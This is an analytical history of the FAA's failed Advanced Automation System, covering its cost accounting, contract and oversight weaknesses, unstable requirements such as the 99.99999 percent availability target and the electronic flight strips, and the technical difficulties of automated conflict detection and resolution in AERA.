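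All of these are rough estimates. The FAA had never worked out in detail what it had salvaged, so the auditors relied largely on program managers' judgment some years later. IBM had also billed nearly $700 million for management and engineering without assigning it to any segment, and the auditors divided this up by a method Lockheed Martin proposed. GAO divided it differently and arrived at $1,006 million for ISSS instead of $806 million. GAO's totals for the whole program, $2.65 billion spent and $1.09 billion salvaged, were close to the Inspector General's, but both offices got their information from the FAA.

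The FAA lost a larger share of what it spent on the automation itself. About $374 million of the salvaged money had gone into modernizing the en route centers, which the FAA needed to do anyway. Excluding that money, the FAA lost about two thirds of what it spent.

The $2.6 billion also seems to leave out a good deal of research spending. Li put the cost of the design contest at about $700 million and said about 60 percent came from the FAA's research budget. The Inspector General counted only $277 million for the contest, almost exactly the other 40 percent. If the Inspector General left out the research money, the FAA spent about $3 billion in all. Li also gave the 1988 estimate as $4.3 billion instead of $4.8 billion, probably because his figure excludes $436 million for research. On his figures, the expected cost had risen by $1.6 billion by late 1993, rather than the $1.1 billion in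 the usual comparison.

The FAA spent or committed about $655 million on four interim projects to keep the old equipment going, and GAO attributed these projects to the program's delays. But the largest, at about $400 million, began in 1987, before IBM had won the contract, so IBM's delays can't have been the reason for it.

The program failed before it got as far as letting software control traffic. The Inspector General lists $48 million for AERA, the work on automated decisions, which is less than 2 percent of the total. The Inspector General counts $42 million of that as salvaged because MITRE's work led to a conflict probe that the FAA was still developing. Research money outside these accounts probably paid for more of the AERA work, since Nelson estimates that about 150 people were working on it at MITRE around 1990. Even so, almost all the money went on workstations, networks and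 the software to run them. The FAA spent $29 million on ACCC, the segment that would have run AERA, before canceling it.

### Building before the design was finished

Federal guidance divided a large purchase into five phases so that an agency could find out whether a system was feasible before paying for production. GAO told Congress in March 1999 that the FAA had combined several of these phases because it thought this would be faster. The DOT Office of Inspector General traced many of the program's problems to this decision. Key components still needed considerable research when IBM won the contract, and the FAA tried to do research, development and production at the same time.

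The trouble began during the design contest. GAO found that the FAA had let IBM and Hughes enter major design reviews with incomplete documents and an unfinished analysis of the requirements. IBM, for example, had not fully worked out how to process and display flight plans electronically. The FAA judged the work good enough to award the contract and put off the open questions until afterwards, but added no time to the schedule for answering them. IBM's programmers therefore started writing software for an incomplete design.

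They also had too little time to find their mistakes. ISSS needed about a million lines of code in Ada, a fairly new programming language. IBM planned to write it in six installments, but soon found that it needed a seventh and seven more months. The schedule allowed ten months for formal testing and for fixing any problems it revealed. IBM had planned to demonstrate parts of the software early to find problems before then. But the software was late, so IBM narrowed some demonstrations and postponed others, which made it harder to tell how serious the delays were.

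The FAA had set the schedule and had not let bidders propose their own. IBM officials told GAO that they had considered the schedule unrealistic but had accepted the challenge. FAA officials replied that IBM had agreed to it and had expressed no reservations at the time. Both statements may well be true, because a company competing for a $3.5 billion contract has little reason to tell the customer that the schedule is impossible, especially if its rival is unlikely to do so.

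### Weak oversight and open-ended payment

In 1990 IBM had more than 1,500 people on the program. The FAA had about 60 at its headquarters, 43 of them technical staff, plus more than 340 people from six support contractors. Few of the FAA's own people were following the software. The Volpe Center, a research center within the Department of Transportation, reported in April 1992 that the FAA was not monitoring software development adequately and should add staff to the branch responsible. The FAA added two people. Li concluded that because of this weak oversight, the FAA did not always learn of IBM's lack of progress in time.

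The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checked IBM's costs for the FAA, issued about 430 reports on the program. In March 1994 its auditors recommended disapproving the contractor's system for estimating costs, because known faults had gone uncorrected and the estimates were unreliable. But cost audits check whether a company has charged correctly for its hours, and they reveal little about whether its code works. Even the costs were hard to follow, because the contract let IBM bill for managing all five segments together. FAA officials told the DOT Office of Inspector General that they should have required a breakdown by segment.

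The payment terms put most of the risk on the government. Under a fixed-price contract, the company pays for any hours beyond its estimate, while under a cost-reimbursement contract, the customer pays. The AAS contract used both kinds, but the FAA paid more than 80 percent of the $1.5 billion on cost-reimbursement terms, which covered major parts of the software. Each time the ISSS schedule slipped, IBM's programmers worked longer and the FAA's bill grew. *Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Advanced Automation System (AAS)*, a case study for systems engineers by Hilburn, Squires and colleagues, reports that the FAA expected to pay about $500 per line of code and ended up paying $700 to $900.

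These terms were reasonable. Agencies generally use them when nobody can say how much work a job will take, and a company asked to build AAS at a fixed price would probably have refused or charged much more. They became so expensive here because the FAA had accepted an open-ended bill without the staff to check what it was getting, and had planned its budget as if it knew how much work was needed.

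The contract combined fixed-price work with work whose costs the government paid, so a contractor could gain by charging fixed-price work to the government-paid part. In March 1994, the Inspector General asked the defense auditors whether this had happened. They answered that the contract's structure left no practical way to prove it. The audits found no sign of fraud except in one case involving $35 million in leasing costs, which investigators were still pursuing in 1998.

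### Were procurement rules to blame?

In 1998 the DOT Office of Inspector General described a consensus that AAS had failed because the FAA and IBM were too ambitious, the FAA supervised the software poorly and never stabilized its requirements, and the original contract described the work badly. The auditors and review teams who shared this view had read one another's reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be. On software oversight, for example, the Inspector General adopted GAO's opinion. But GAO had found unsettled requirements and an unrealistic schedule as early as 1990, when the program was 13 months late and its outcome was still unknown, so hindsight can't explain the whole diagnosis.

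The Clinton administration put more of the blame on government rules. In 1994 it wanted to move air traffic control out of the FAA and into a government-owned corporation. In speeches early that year, Hinson (1994) presented this as a way around "inflexible personnel rules and burdensome procurement regulations". The FAA made the same case in its annual report for fiscal 1994, and added the rules on financing. White House officials considered several versions of the reform that spring, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Document of the Week* shows. The troubles of AAS were an obvious argument for any of them, including the mildest, which would have kept air traffic control in the FAA and given it more flexible rules.

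Li rejected the argument as an explanation of AAS's problems. The administration had requested just over $2.9 billion for the program, and Congress had provided about $2.6 billion. Congress cut the rest because the program was in trouble. For example, it refused to buy consoles before their software worked. The procurement rules on inviting and judging bids had ceased to apply by July 1988, before the delays he was describing. The rules that still applied required agencies to supervise their contractors, which the FAA had not done well enough. GAO added in *Air Traffic Control*, its May 1994 testimony on the proposed corporation, that an exemption from the rules would not greatly speed up the installation of new equipment.

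This answer is convincing for the years after 1988 but less complete for the four years before, when the FAA ran a contest that settled too little. Arguably, a less formal process would have let the agency work through the requirements with a single company. Nelson recalls a widespread feeling that the best system would have combined parts of both designs, which the contest made difficult. Yet the FAA itself chose to take shortcuts in the design reviews. If it had followed the phased guidance more closely, it would have had to settle more of the design before ordering production.

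In October 1995, Congress freed the FAA from many of the rules, which provided a rough test of the argument. The terminal system that the FAA ordered the following year also soon fell behind schedule.

The complaint about personnel rules has a little more merit. FAA lawyers told the DOT Office of Inspector General that disciplining anyone for the failure would have been extremely difficult, because a supervisor first had to document poor performance and give the employee time to improve. But supervisors had not documented any poor performance, and had consistently rated every manager with a substantial role in AAS "Fully Successful" or better.

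### Nelson's defense of the program

Nelson thinks the program's concept and scope were sound, and that the FAA, Congress and the budget offices failed to manage the risk. He thinks the auditors misjudged its size. His colleagues at MITRE complained afterwards that the program had been a "big bang", an attempt to change everything at once, but he thinks they were following a new fashion for systems that evolve gradually.

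Nelson's main evidence is the benefit-cost analysis he worked on at MITRE. The first phase, which ended in mid-1985, used the FAA's own figures for what the system would cost to buy. In the second phase, from 1987 to 1989, the team made an independent estimate that allowed for the usual problems in such programs, and the expected cost was substantially higher than the FAA's estimate. Around 1994, Nelson read about the program's rising costs in a magazine, and he remembers the new figures as very close to what the team had predicted seven years before. If he remembers correctly, the overrun should not have surprised anyone, and a sponsor that had budgeted for it might not have panicked.

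The analysis also found that those who paid for AAS would not be the ones who gained from it. The FAA had said in 1985 that its modernization plan would reduce costs to the taxpayer, and its planners had earlier hoped that AERA would save $300 million a year, but Nelson's team could not find any savings for the FAA. Nelson estimated that the equipment would cost more to operate and maintain, because each sector would have several large displays with their own processors instead of one main display. Merging the radar rooms would save some staff, but controllers' pay depended on how much traffic their facility handled, so those who remained in the big new centers would earn more. Overall, AAS would at best leave the FAA's running costs unchanged, not counting the billions needed to build it.

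The gains would have gone to airlines and other airspace users, who could have flown more direct routes under AERA. Nelson says these gains comfortably outweighed the costs, even at the team's higher cost estimate. But a member of Congress who looked only at the FAA's budget would have seen a large expense and no saving.

Finishing the system could have been worthwhile, but only if the benefits lasted and the costs stopped rising. In April 1993, the Volpe Center estimated that ACCC and AERA together would bring airlines more than $1 billion in benefits over three years, according to Li. The FAA estimated at the time that the remaining work would cost about $3.3 billion. At $1 billion every three years, the benefits would take about ten years to cover that, or thirteen under the 1994 task force's higher cost estimate, ignoring interest. This comparison is crude, because traffic was growing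 and the FAA had to replace its old equipment anyway.

Li also reported that the FAA by then planned to introduce AERA in three steps and expected the last two to bring airlines the same benefits, since they differed only in that the last would be fully automated. This weakens the case for full automation, because any extra gain from it would have had to come from lower costs for the FAA itself, where Nelson's team found no savings.

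Nelson was there, and he is open about the limits of what he knows. But he was writing thirty years later and no longer has the results of the 1987 analysis, so nobody can check how close the prediction was. His belief that Congress canceled the program shows that his memory of the period isn't always reliable. The 1994 figures were also forecasts, because the FAA never finished AAS. At best, his team's 1987 forecast agreed with another one made seven years later, and the true cost might have been higher than either.

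Even if he remembers correctly, the program's scope may still have contributed to the collapse. A careful estimate in 1987 would have been high largely because the FAA wanted to replace the equipment in every kind of facility, merge most of the facilities, and write a kind of software that few people had written before. The auditors would call that too ambitious, and Nelson calls it a risk that the FAA should have planned for. They agree that the FAA committed to a cost and schedule it had good reason to doubt, but disagree about whether a program of the same size would have succeeded with more money, more time and better management, which nobody tried.

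When the FAA ended TAAS and ACCC, it could terminate them for default, which meant accusing the contractor of breaking the contract, or for the convenience of the government, which meant paying to close them down. Its lawyers' analysis supported convenience. A lawsuit over default would have been slow and expensive even if the FAA won. Many FAA employees also believed that the agency had no adequate case, because it had constantly changed the requirements and was partly responsible for the delays and the rising cost. If they had testified to that, they would have helped the contractor. In 1990 FAA officials had told GAO that IBM's performance was the key factor in the delay, but four years later the agency chose not to argue that in court.

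## How did its requirements grow, and why were they never settled?

Between July 1988 and June 1994, the FAA and its contractor modified the AAS contract more than 300 times, or about once a week, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. Some modifications only adjusted prices or added money, but others changed what the system had to do. FAA officials told the auditors that the agency had changed requirements with little regard for the effect on cost and schedule.

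Requirements creep is growth or change in what a system must do after the customer has fixed its design or contract. The FAA did add some requirements this way, but it also asked for a degree of reliability that nobody could test, and it went years without deciding what controllers should see on their screens.

### Three seconds a year

Availability is the share of time a system works as required. The FAA wanted key parts of AAS to be available 99.99999 percent of the time. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so this allowed

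31,536,000 × 0.0000001 = 3.15 seconds of downtime a year.

When the FAA restructured the program, it allowed the systems that replaced AAS up to five minutes of downtime a year, about 95 times the 3.15 seconds allowed for AAS.

*Next generation air traffic control automation* (Debelack, Dehn and colleagues, 1995) explains what the original figure meant for the design. Its authors worked at Loral, IBM's successor on the contract. The system counted as unavailable when two or more controllers' positions were responding too slowly at the same time. A response was too slow if it took more than about one second for radar and display commands, or more than two or three seconds for most planning entries. Critical functions could be down for three seconds a year, conflict detection for 32 seconds, and planning and the recording of display data for about two and a half minutes.

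The engineers could easily have met these limits if only hardware failures had counted. But software fails too, and three seconds of downtime a year left no time to restart a processor, or even a single program. The system therefore had to recover without restarting anything.

If a processor running one of the central flight-data programs fails, a standby copy of the program, already loaded on another processor, takes over. The standby's data is up to date because it has been receiving either the same inputs as the first copy or every change the first copy made. The other programs don't need to know which processor has taken over, since their connections to the standby are already open. Processors work in groups of three or four that keep track of their own members, and no central program manages the recovery. The failure of such a program "could use many years of budget".

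The processors also needed two networks. The main one was made up of several local networks, one of which was always kept spare. The backup used different technology and communication rules, so that one fault would be less likely to disable both. Much of the traffic on the main network was between programs and their standby copies. The requirement also affected the application programmers, who had to make each program respond to every input even if the programs it relied on did not.

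The Inspector General describes the resulting software design as very complicated, but nobody has worked out how much the three-second limit added to the program's cost. Debelack and colleagues, who were describing their own company's work, write that the basic architecture stayed the same while thousands of individual requirements changed. If so, the recovery mechanisms may have changed less than the functions that ran on them.

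Nobody could have tested the requirement directly. If each failure stopped the system for 30 seconds, a limit of 3.15 seconds a year would allow one failure every nine and a half years. The FAA's *Reliability, Maintainability, and Availability (RMA) Handbook* (2008) gives a rule of thumb of testing for about ten times the required interval between failures. That would mean running one site for 95 years, or 20 sites for almost five. The five-minute limit would allow ten such failures a year, and testing for that would take one site a year.

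Calculation could not replace testing. The handbook gives the example of two computers that each fail once every 30,000 hours on average and take half an hour to repair. If one always takes over when the other fails, the pair should fail only about once in a billion hours. But one of the two fails every 15,000 hours on average, so if the takeover goes wrong one time in a hundred, the pair fails every 1.5 million hours. If it goes wrong five times in a hundred, the pair fails every 300,000 hours. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on how often the takeover works, which engineers can't know in advance because they can't list every way the software might fail.

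The contract dealt with this problem by letting the contractor exclude the downtime a defect had caused once it had corrected the defect. A system could therefore be down for an hour in a year and still meet the three-second requirement, as long as the contractor fixed the defect responsible. Debelack and colleagues thought the requirement could be met only with this exclusion.

An average also doesn't show whether failures are short or long. A system that fails for two hours every 20 million hours has an availability of 99.99999 percent, but so does one that fails for three seconds every year. The two-hour failure could disrupt traffic across a region, while controllers would barely notice the three-second one. The FAA handbook therefore recommends dropping availability as a contract requirement and specifying things that engineers can measure, such as recovery time.

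The FAA had a reason to be strict, since controllers who relied on automation to handle more traffic would find it harder to manage without it. But the strictest limit did not apply to conflict detection, and the handbook sets 99.999 percent availability, close to the five-minute limit, for services whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. In 1986, two years before IBM won the contract, GAO testimony summarized by the IT Law Wiki had already listed the extremely high availability requirement among the program's risks.

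A related problem was still unsolved when the program collapsed. ISSS, the segment meant to provide new workstations, would still get its flight data from the centers' existing Host computers. If the Host failed, the workstations could keep running on their own data. But controllers would keep changing altitudes and routes during the outage, so when the Host came back, its records would no longer match those on the workstations. According to GAO, IBM told Congress in March 1993 that it did not know how to solve this but was convinced that it would. By April 1994 the FAA was considering several ways to keep the system running through such a recovery and through software upgrades, at an estimated cost of $350 million, but Li reported that the FAA had not chosen one.

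The availability figure was one of six requirements that the FAA relaxed or eliminated because it thought they added unnecessary cost. The Inspector General does not name the other five.

### Electronic flight strips

The FAA had been planning to replace paper flight strips since at least 1983. In that year's transition strategy, Zellweger expected the new workstations to reduce the number of controllers needed, particularly by automating the display and entry of flight data. Electronic strips were therefore part of the case for buying the workstations.

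IBM apparently underestimated the work involved. Nextgov (2007) recounts a March 1990 trade press report that after winning the contract, IBM studied how controllers worked and found that it needed to provide functions it had not anticipated, including an on-screen simulation of the paper strips. William Carson, IBM's project manager, called replacing the strips "the biggest transition step". *Advanced Automation Systems design* (Benel, Dancey and colleagues, 1989), an overview by IBM engineers, had already discussed the strips alongside availability.

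A strip is easy to draw on a screen, but the designers also had to decide which of the controllers' habits with paper strips to reproduce. Having the computer sort the strips, for example, would save work but might disrupt an arrangement that meant something to the controller. The new system would keep much of the labor it was supposed to save if controllers still had to sort and mark the strips by hand.

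Research at the time did not clearly support copying the paper strips exactly. The Flight Safety Foundation (1996) describes a 1993 study in which controllers who did not have to mark their strips tended to respond sooner and grant more requests. They also seemed better at anticipating their next tasks. This suggests that some of the work with strips was a burden rather than a help. But paper also served as a backup when computers failed, and a study of workload can't measure how useful that backup was.

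The FAA could not settle the question, and had trouble deciding even the color of the displays. In November 1989, it and IBM had about 135 unresolved requirements issues for ISSS, according to GAO. By April 1990 they had reduced these to about 45, but still had not decided how to display tables of data and aeronautical charts. In April 1992 the Volpe Center warned that the schedule was at high risk because the electronic strips and screen formats were undefined. GAO found the same issues open a year later, and in April 1994 Li was still criticizing the FAA for not deciding on the format of the strips.

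The requirements were never settled partly because no one person had the authority to decide them. Program managers asked controllers and maintenance technicians what would suit them best, then tried to follow the answers as they changed. In March 1993 the FAA acknowledged that it generally took too long to respond to technical issues. It let the program director decide on requirements that did not affect cost or schedule, and sent other changes to a council chaired by the head of the agency. It also gave three senior officials, from the program office and the units responsible for air traffic and equipment, the final say on open questions. The officials resolved some of these questions, but by then IBM had been writing software for more than four years.

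IBM's electronic strips never replaced the paper ones. Nextgov reported that controllers were still using paper in 2007, seventeen years after Carson said it had to be eliminated.

### Ten controllers review AERA 1

The review of AERA 1 went much better. The original specification had four parts. One predicted each aircraft's path, two looked for conflicts with other aircraft and with restricted airspace, and the fourth estimated how busy a sector would be. The FAA asked ten working controllers, six from en route centers and four from terminal areas, whether these functions would help them approve more direct routes.

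They spent about twelve weeks reading documents, questioning engineers and considering how they would use each tool. Neumann described their conclusions in his 1985 talk, published by the Transportation Research Board. The controllers' view was that the original version would not meet its goal. It would give them more work without any benefit to airlines. They recommended six more functions:

| Function | What it would do |
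|---|---|
| Trial planning | Test a proposed change to a flight for conflicts before the controller makes it |
| Conformance monitoring | Check whether an aircraft is where its predicted path says it should be |
| Reconformance aid | Help the controller bring the aircraft and its predicted path back into agreement |
| Flow restriction check | Warn of flights that would break local or national traffic limits |
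| Reminders | Alert the controller when a planned altitude change is due |
| Limited resolution aid | Offer up to four possible solutions to a problem, on request |

The FAA changed the contract to include the essential parts of these recommendations. The additions went beyond the specification, but most were necessary for the system's original purpose. Warnings alone would have given controllers extra work. A controller who learned of a conflict twenty minutes ahead would still have had to find a safe change, and without trial planning the computer couldn't check whether that change would cause another conflict.

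Most of these functions were not new. Lipps and Swedish had included trial planning, reminders and checks on whether aircraft were following their predicted paths in their 1983 description of AERA 1. The controllers were largely restoring what the narrower specification had left out.

The resolution aid is a more doubtful case, since it brought forward something Lipps and Swedish had planned for AERA 2. Neumann said it would have only a limited number of strategies and would sometimes find no solution. He also said it was not needed for safety, because traffic would be much the same as before.

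The ten reviewers judged the system from documents and interviews, so their prediction about workload was an informed opinion, not a measurement. But they gave it during the design contest, when both competitors could still make the changes to their designs. Finding the same gaps after IBM had written the code would have been much more expensive.

### Merging the facilities

The largest change was in where controllers would work. Under the 1983 strategy, the FAA would move the radar rooms near airports into 23 large sites: the 20 continental en route centers, the New York radar room, and facilities in Anchorage and Honolulu. Nelson remembers that the plan covered about 180 terminal facilities. GAO counted 230 facilities in all, including the en route centers.

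The plan shaped the design of AAS. The last segment of AAS, ACCC, would combine terminal and en route control in one system at each site. TAAS, the terminal segment, was a step towards ACCC. The FAA would gradually move terminal traffic into the combined system and give each airport tower new equipment as its radar room moved.

In March 1993, almost five years after signing the contract, the FAA decided to merge far fewer facilities. It now wanted to keep all 22 en route centers (including those in Alaska and Hawaii), create nine large terminal facilities, and leave about 170 others where they were. One reason was that a catastrophic failure at a merged site would affect so much traffic. A fire in the building, for example, could disrupt control across a region, however reliable the computers were.

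Politics may have mattered too. *Federal Aviation Administration, Advanced Automation System* (Leveson, 1996) reproduces a newsgroup discussion in which one participant wrote that merging certain facilities had "proved to be politically unacceptable". The participant gave no evidence, but the plan would have closed many local workplaces. Nelson's team had found little financial reason to insist on it, and he had favored keeping some large terminal facilities as backups.

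Some costs rose even though the FAA had scaled back its plans. TAAS now had to work on its own instead of leading into ACCC, and Li estimated that redesigning it would cost $100 million. The FAA also planned to spend about $350 million on separate systems for the roughly 170 facilities that would no longer be merged. Merging fewer facilities would save some money, but in 1993 the FAA did not know whether the overall cost would rise or fall.

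FAA officials told the Inspector General that the agency had never formally amended the contract to reflect important changes in its consolidation plans. IBM was therefore still under contract to build a system for a network of facilities the FAA no longer intended to create. Congress had also withheld some money for the later segments because the FAA had not issued its consolidation plan.

### How one change spreads

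Even a smaller change, to how centers would switch to new workstations, was expensive because it came late. In 1983 Zellweger ruled out mixing old and new workstations in a center's live operations. Each center would switch everything at once, and could go back to the complete old system if necessary. By 1990 the FAA wanted to switch one sector at a time, so that a problem with the new equipment would affect only part of a center.

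The new approach changes the design, though it sounds safer. Programmers have to write and maintain connections between old and new workstations so that both share the same flight data and a controller using one kind can hand an aircraft to a controller using the other. There are also more arrangements to test. A center with 40 sectors has only two if it switches all at once (all old or all new), 41 if it switches one sector at a time in a fixed order, and more if the order can vary.

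Training changes too, because controllers have to know what their colleagues on the other equipment can see. Zellweger had wanted to limit the number of arrangements during the transition, partly to avoid human error. The change therefore reduced one risk but made human error more likely.

In 1990, IBM's test schedule already had many overlapping activities, and GAO warned that a delay to one could delay all of ISSS. The FAA lengthened the schedule again that year to settle open issues and add new requirements, and its officials expected the rest of AAS to slip by about as much as ISSS.

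Software volatility is the amount of code that programmers add, modify or delete to meet the requirements, as a percentage of the total. By 1994, the volatility of ISSS, a system of about a million lines, was about 100 percent. The Inspector General explains this as every line needing to be rewritten once, on average.

The figure doesn't measure how much of the rewriting resulted from changing requirements, though it is often cited as evidence of them. Programmers also rewrite code because it fails to meet a requirement that hasn't changed, and IBM had many such failures. The figure was also published without a time period, so it is hard to compare with figures from other projects. It does show that the number of lines IBM had written was a poor measure of how much of ISSS was finished.

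### Different problems, different remedies

"Unstable requirements" is too broad a diagnosis to be much use, because the FAA's requirements went wrong in different ways.

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is wrong | 99.99999 percent availability | Compare it with what controllers need, and restate it in a form that engineers can test |
| Nobody has decided | Format of the flight strips | Let controllers try competing versions, then have one official choose by a fixed date |
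| Users discover a real need | Trial planning in AERA 1 | Involve users early, and keep time and money in reserve for what they find |
| Someone adds a feature | An early version of AERA in ISSS | Estimate the full effect first, and leave the feature for a later version if the system can work without it |

In 1993, airlines were short of money and the FAA wanted to give them more direct routes sooner, so it decided to put some AERA functions into ISSS instead of waiting for ACCC. The airlines would have benefited, but ISSS was already about three years late, and the functions weren't needed to replace the old workstations.

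The consolidation plan was one of the wrong requirements, but a technical review alone could not have corrected it. The FAA needed to decide which facilities to keep before ordering a system designed around them. If it couldn't decide, it could have ordered terminal equipment that would work in either separate or merged facilities.

A freeze on changes, the usual advice for requirements creep, would have helped with only some of these problems. In March 1993 IBM limited software changes to mandatory ones. This could keep out optional features, but programmers still needed to know what an electronic strip should look like. Freezing the requirements before the controllers reviewed AERA 1 would have been worse, because it would have preserved a version they expected to add work without benefiting anyone. A freeze would also have kept the three-second limit.

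The FAA's 2008 handbook recommends two independent systems for the most critical services, so neither has to meet an extreme requirement alone. It also recommends planning for the second system from the start. In many cases, the FAA had bought a backup only after the main system failed to reach the required availability.

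## Was the decision-making itself beyond the software?

The collapse of AAS is weak evidence about whether AERA 3 would have made good decisions, because nobody had a complete version to test. But the engineers did face real technical problems. Researchers in the United States and Europe kept working on those problems for decades, and their results are better evidence.

The prototypes left important parts of AERA 3 untried. Nelson recalls that MITRE's engineers wrote specifications and prototyped what would appear on controllers' screens, while contractors wrote the AERA 3 code. He thinks the distance between the two groups slowed the work. He was most concerned with how a human would supervise the system and how it would connect to flow management. Nobody had prototyped either in any depth when the work stopped in 1994.

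The doubts had started much earlier. In October 1985, Paul Neumann of the FAA told the Transportation Research Board's workshop that GAO staff wanted a demonstration that AERA's functions were feasible and would make controllers more productive. The FAA was considering building up to a full demonstration of AERA 2 in small steps.

### A ten-knot error in the wind

AERA had to predict where aircraft would be about twenty minutes ahead, and a small error in the forecast wind matters a great deal over that time. Suppose two aircraft are flying at 480 knots at the same altitude, one north and one east. Their paths cross at a right angle, and the eastbound aircraft is due at the crossing 30 seconds after the other. At eight nautical miles a minute, it is four miles behind, so the closest they come is

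4 / √2 = 2.8 nautical miles.

This is a conflict, since they need five. Now suppose that the forecast for the east–west wind is wrong by 10 knots. Over 20 minutes, this moves the eastbound aircraft

10 × 20/60 = 3.3 nautical miles

forward or back along its path. It hardly affects the timing of the northbound aircraft, for which it is a crosswind. The eastbound aircraft could therefore be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.3 miles behind, and the true gap could be anywhere from

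(4 − 3.3) / √2 = 0.5 to (4 + 3.3) / √2 = 5.2 nautical miles.

The warning would probably be right, because the aircraft would stay five miles apart only if the forecast were wrong by more than 9 knots in the direction that increased their separation. But the computer couldn't determine whether the aircraft were heading for a near collision or a slight breach of the rules.

Detection is harder when the computer predicts that two aircraft will pass six miles apart. The same wind error could bring them within 3.6 miles of each other, and a conflict probe that warned only of predicted gaps below five miles would miss them. To catch every such case, the probe must also warn of wider gaps, and some of those warnings will be false. The table shows how this trade-off changes with how far ahead the probe predicts, for aircraft crossing at a right angle.

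| Minutes ahead | Position error from a 10-knot wind error | Predicted gap below which the probe must warn | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 miles | 5.6 miles | 11% |
| 10 | 1.7 miles | 6.2 miles | 19% |
| 20 | 3.3 miles | 7.4 miles | 32% |

The last column assumes that predicted gaps are spread evenly and that the wind error affects only one aircraft and never exceeds 10 knots. In reality, speeds and routes are uncertain too. Neumann told the Transportation Research Board's workshop that looking further ahead would conflict with the aim of few false and missed alarms. He estimated that about 20 minutes would be useful and left the balance to operational testing, which AAS never reached.

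Uncertainty also means that resolving a conflict takes a larger change. With a perfect forecast, the computer could restore five miles of separation by delaying the eastbound aircraft another 23 seconds, which means slowing it by about 9 knots for the whole 20 minutes. Those 9 knots are less than the possible error in the wind forecast. To guarantee five miles despite that error, the computer would have to delay the aircraft by 48 seconds, or slow it by about 18 knots. It could wait for better information instead, but it would then have less time to make the change. Software can handle this choice, and controllers face it too, but a planner that ignored it would either miss conflicts or keep moving aircraft unnecessarily.

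Aircraft that are changing altitude are harder to predict than aircraft in level cruise. In *Transforming the NAS*, Heinz Erzberger, a NASA researcher who designed a later automated system, gives the example of a pilot whom a controller has allowed to choose when to start descending. The start can vary by up to five minutes, in which time an aircraft at 480 knots covers 40 nautical miles. A better wind forecast would not help much, because the ground computer has no data on when the pilot intends to descend.

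### Resolutions, storms and aircraft without data link

Once the software had found a conflict, it had to resolve it without causing another. Neumann expected this to complicate AERA 2 considerably, because the computer would have to check every resolution against all the others. The resolutions also had to save fuel, suit the aircraft and make sense to controllers. He told the Transportation Research Board's workshop that even the simpler aid planned for AERA 1 might remove a conflict but create a problem for flow management further along the route.

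The linear planner that Niedringhaus described in 1989 offered a way to solve several conflicts together, but it required every aircraft to follow its assigned path closely. An aircraft without data link can't receive instructions from a computer, so a controller has to speak to its pilot. An automated sector that admits such aircraft therefore still needs a controller who knows the traffic well enough to direct them. If the sector excludes them, their owners have to buy the equipment or fly elsewhere.

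Storms reduce the usable airspace and make pilots change their plans at the same time. Erzberger describes weather fronts in the eastern United States that together stretched about 400 miles from north to south, with a narrow gap between them. In such weather, controllers may close a large block of airspace, partly because they cannot handle so many rerouting requests by radio.

A computer could do better here, because it can handle many requests at once. In Erzberger's example, two pilots ask to fly through the gap at nearly the same time, and the computer finds that their routes conflict with each other and with a third aircraft beyond the storm. It changes the routes just enough to separate all three while keeping them out of the worst weather. But it also has to limit how many aircraft use the gap, even if it can find a safe path for each one, because there must be room to separate them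 again if several turn away from the storm unexpectedly.

### Flow management without a controller

Flow managers decide how many aircraft to send towards a sector partly by judging how many its controller can handle. If software separates the aircraft instead, flow managers need another way to measure the sector's capacity. They also lose the person who can tell them that the traffic is becoming unmanageable.

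Nelson concluded that once no human worked the sector, the link between the two levels would have to be automated too. Otherwise, people in the flow management unit would have to deal with software that replanned hundreds of flights faster than they could follow. He did not think more code for the sectors would solve this.

Nelson wanted to use the "shadow prices" that Niedringhaus's planner could produce as a by-product. When a computer solves a linear planning problem, it can also calculate a shadow price for each constraint, which is how much the quantity being minimized would rise if the constraint became slightly tighter. In the earlier example with aircraft A, B and D, the best plan delayed A to keep it behind B, and then D to keep it behind A. If A had to stay one second further behind B, both A and D would be delayed by another second, so the shadow price of that constraint is two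 seconds of total delay for each second of extra spacing.

Flow managers, or their software, could use high prices to find where traffic was hard to separate, without looking at every pair of aircraft, and then send fewer flights there. Nelson writes that the idea never got beyond this outline. When he worked with the FAA's flow management office between about 2002 and 2004, he argued for it again without success, and was struck by how much of the office's work people still did by hand. Nobody therefore showed whether this part of AERA 3 would work.

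### The case for expert systems

In the mid-1980s, some researchers thought the problem was the kind of software the FAA was using. They proposed expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human experts, usually in the form "if these conditions hold, do this". The best-known example was MYCIN, which used doctors' rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics.

Antonio Elias of MIT noted in a study for the FAA, *Rule-Based Implementation of Automation Aids for ATC Controllers* (1985), that controllers had accepted few of the automated aids that reached them, even though the aids were soundly designed. He suggested that conventional algorithms suited the job badly. They only work on problems that engineers can state simply and in numbers, but many air traffic problems are poorly defined. They also have to work in every sector to be worth their cost, although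 controllers' methods vary from one sector to the next. And an algorithm may give a correct answer for reasons that a controller can't follow.

A conventional program and a rule-based system would merge two streams of aircraft differently. The conventional program might give each aircraft a slot in the merged stream by minimizing the total change to arrival times. But controllers in one sector might know that a nearby military area is inactive on Saturdays, so some aircraft can take a shortcut and arrive 10 percent sooner. A programmer could add this exception to the algorithm, but would need to add many others for other sectors. In a rule-based system, each sector could have its own rules, which controllers could read and correct.

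MITRE built AIRPAC, an expert system for resolving conflicts between aircraft. When Curtis Shively described it in the Transportation Research Board's volume, it had 98 rules, drawn partly from consultations with controllers. AIRPAC first classified the conflict, for example as a crossing or as one aircraft overtaking another. It then tried maneuvers in the order of preference set by its rules and stopped at the first one that worked.

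In Shively's example, two aircraft at 24,000 feet would conflict in about ten minutes, with one reaching the crossing 19 seconds after the other. AIRPAC first checked whether the later aircraft could turn behind the earlier one, but rejected this because their paths met at too shallow an angle. It then proposed that the later aircraft turn right for three minutes, fly parallel to its original route for one minute, and turn left for three minutes. That aircraft would then reach the crossing two and a half minutes after the other. A controller could ask why AIRPAC had rejected the first option, see the rule responsible, and change the angle in the rule if it seemed wrong.

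This was an advantage over an optimizer that produced only a list of numbers. But AIRPAC had a much easier task than AERA 3. It left out wind, severe weather, sector boundaries and traffic flows. It relied on other programs to predict the conflict and to check that its solution did not cause a new one. It could handle only some conflicts among three aircraft. Shively presented it as an aid for controllers and a way to learn how they make decisions.

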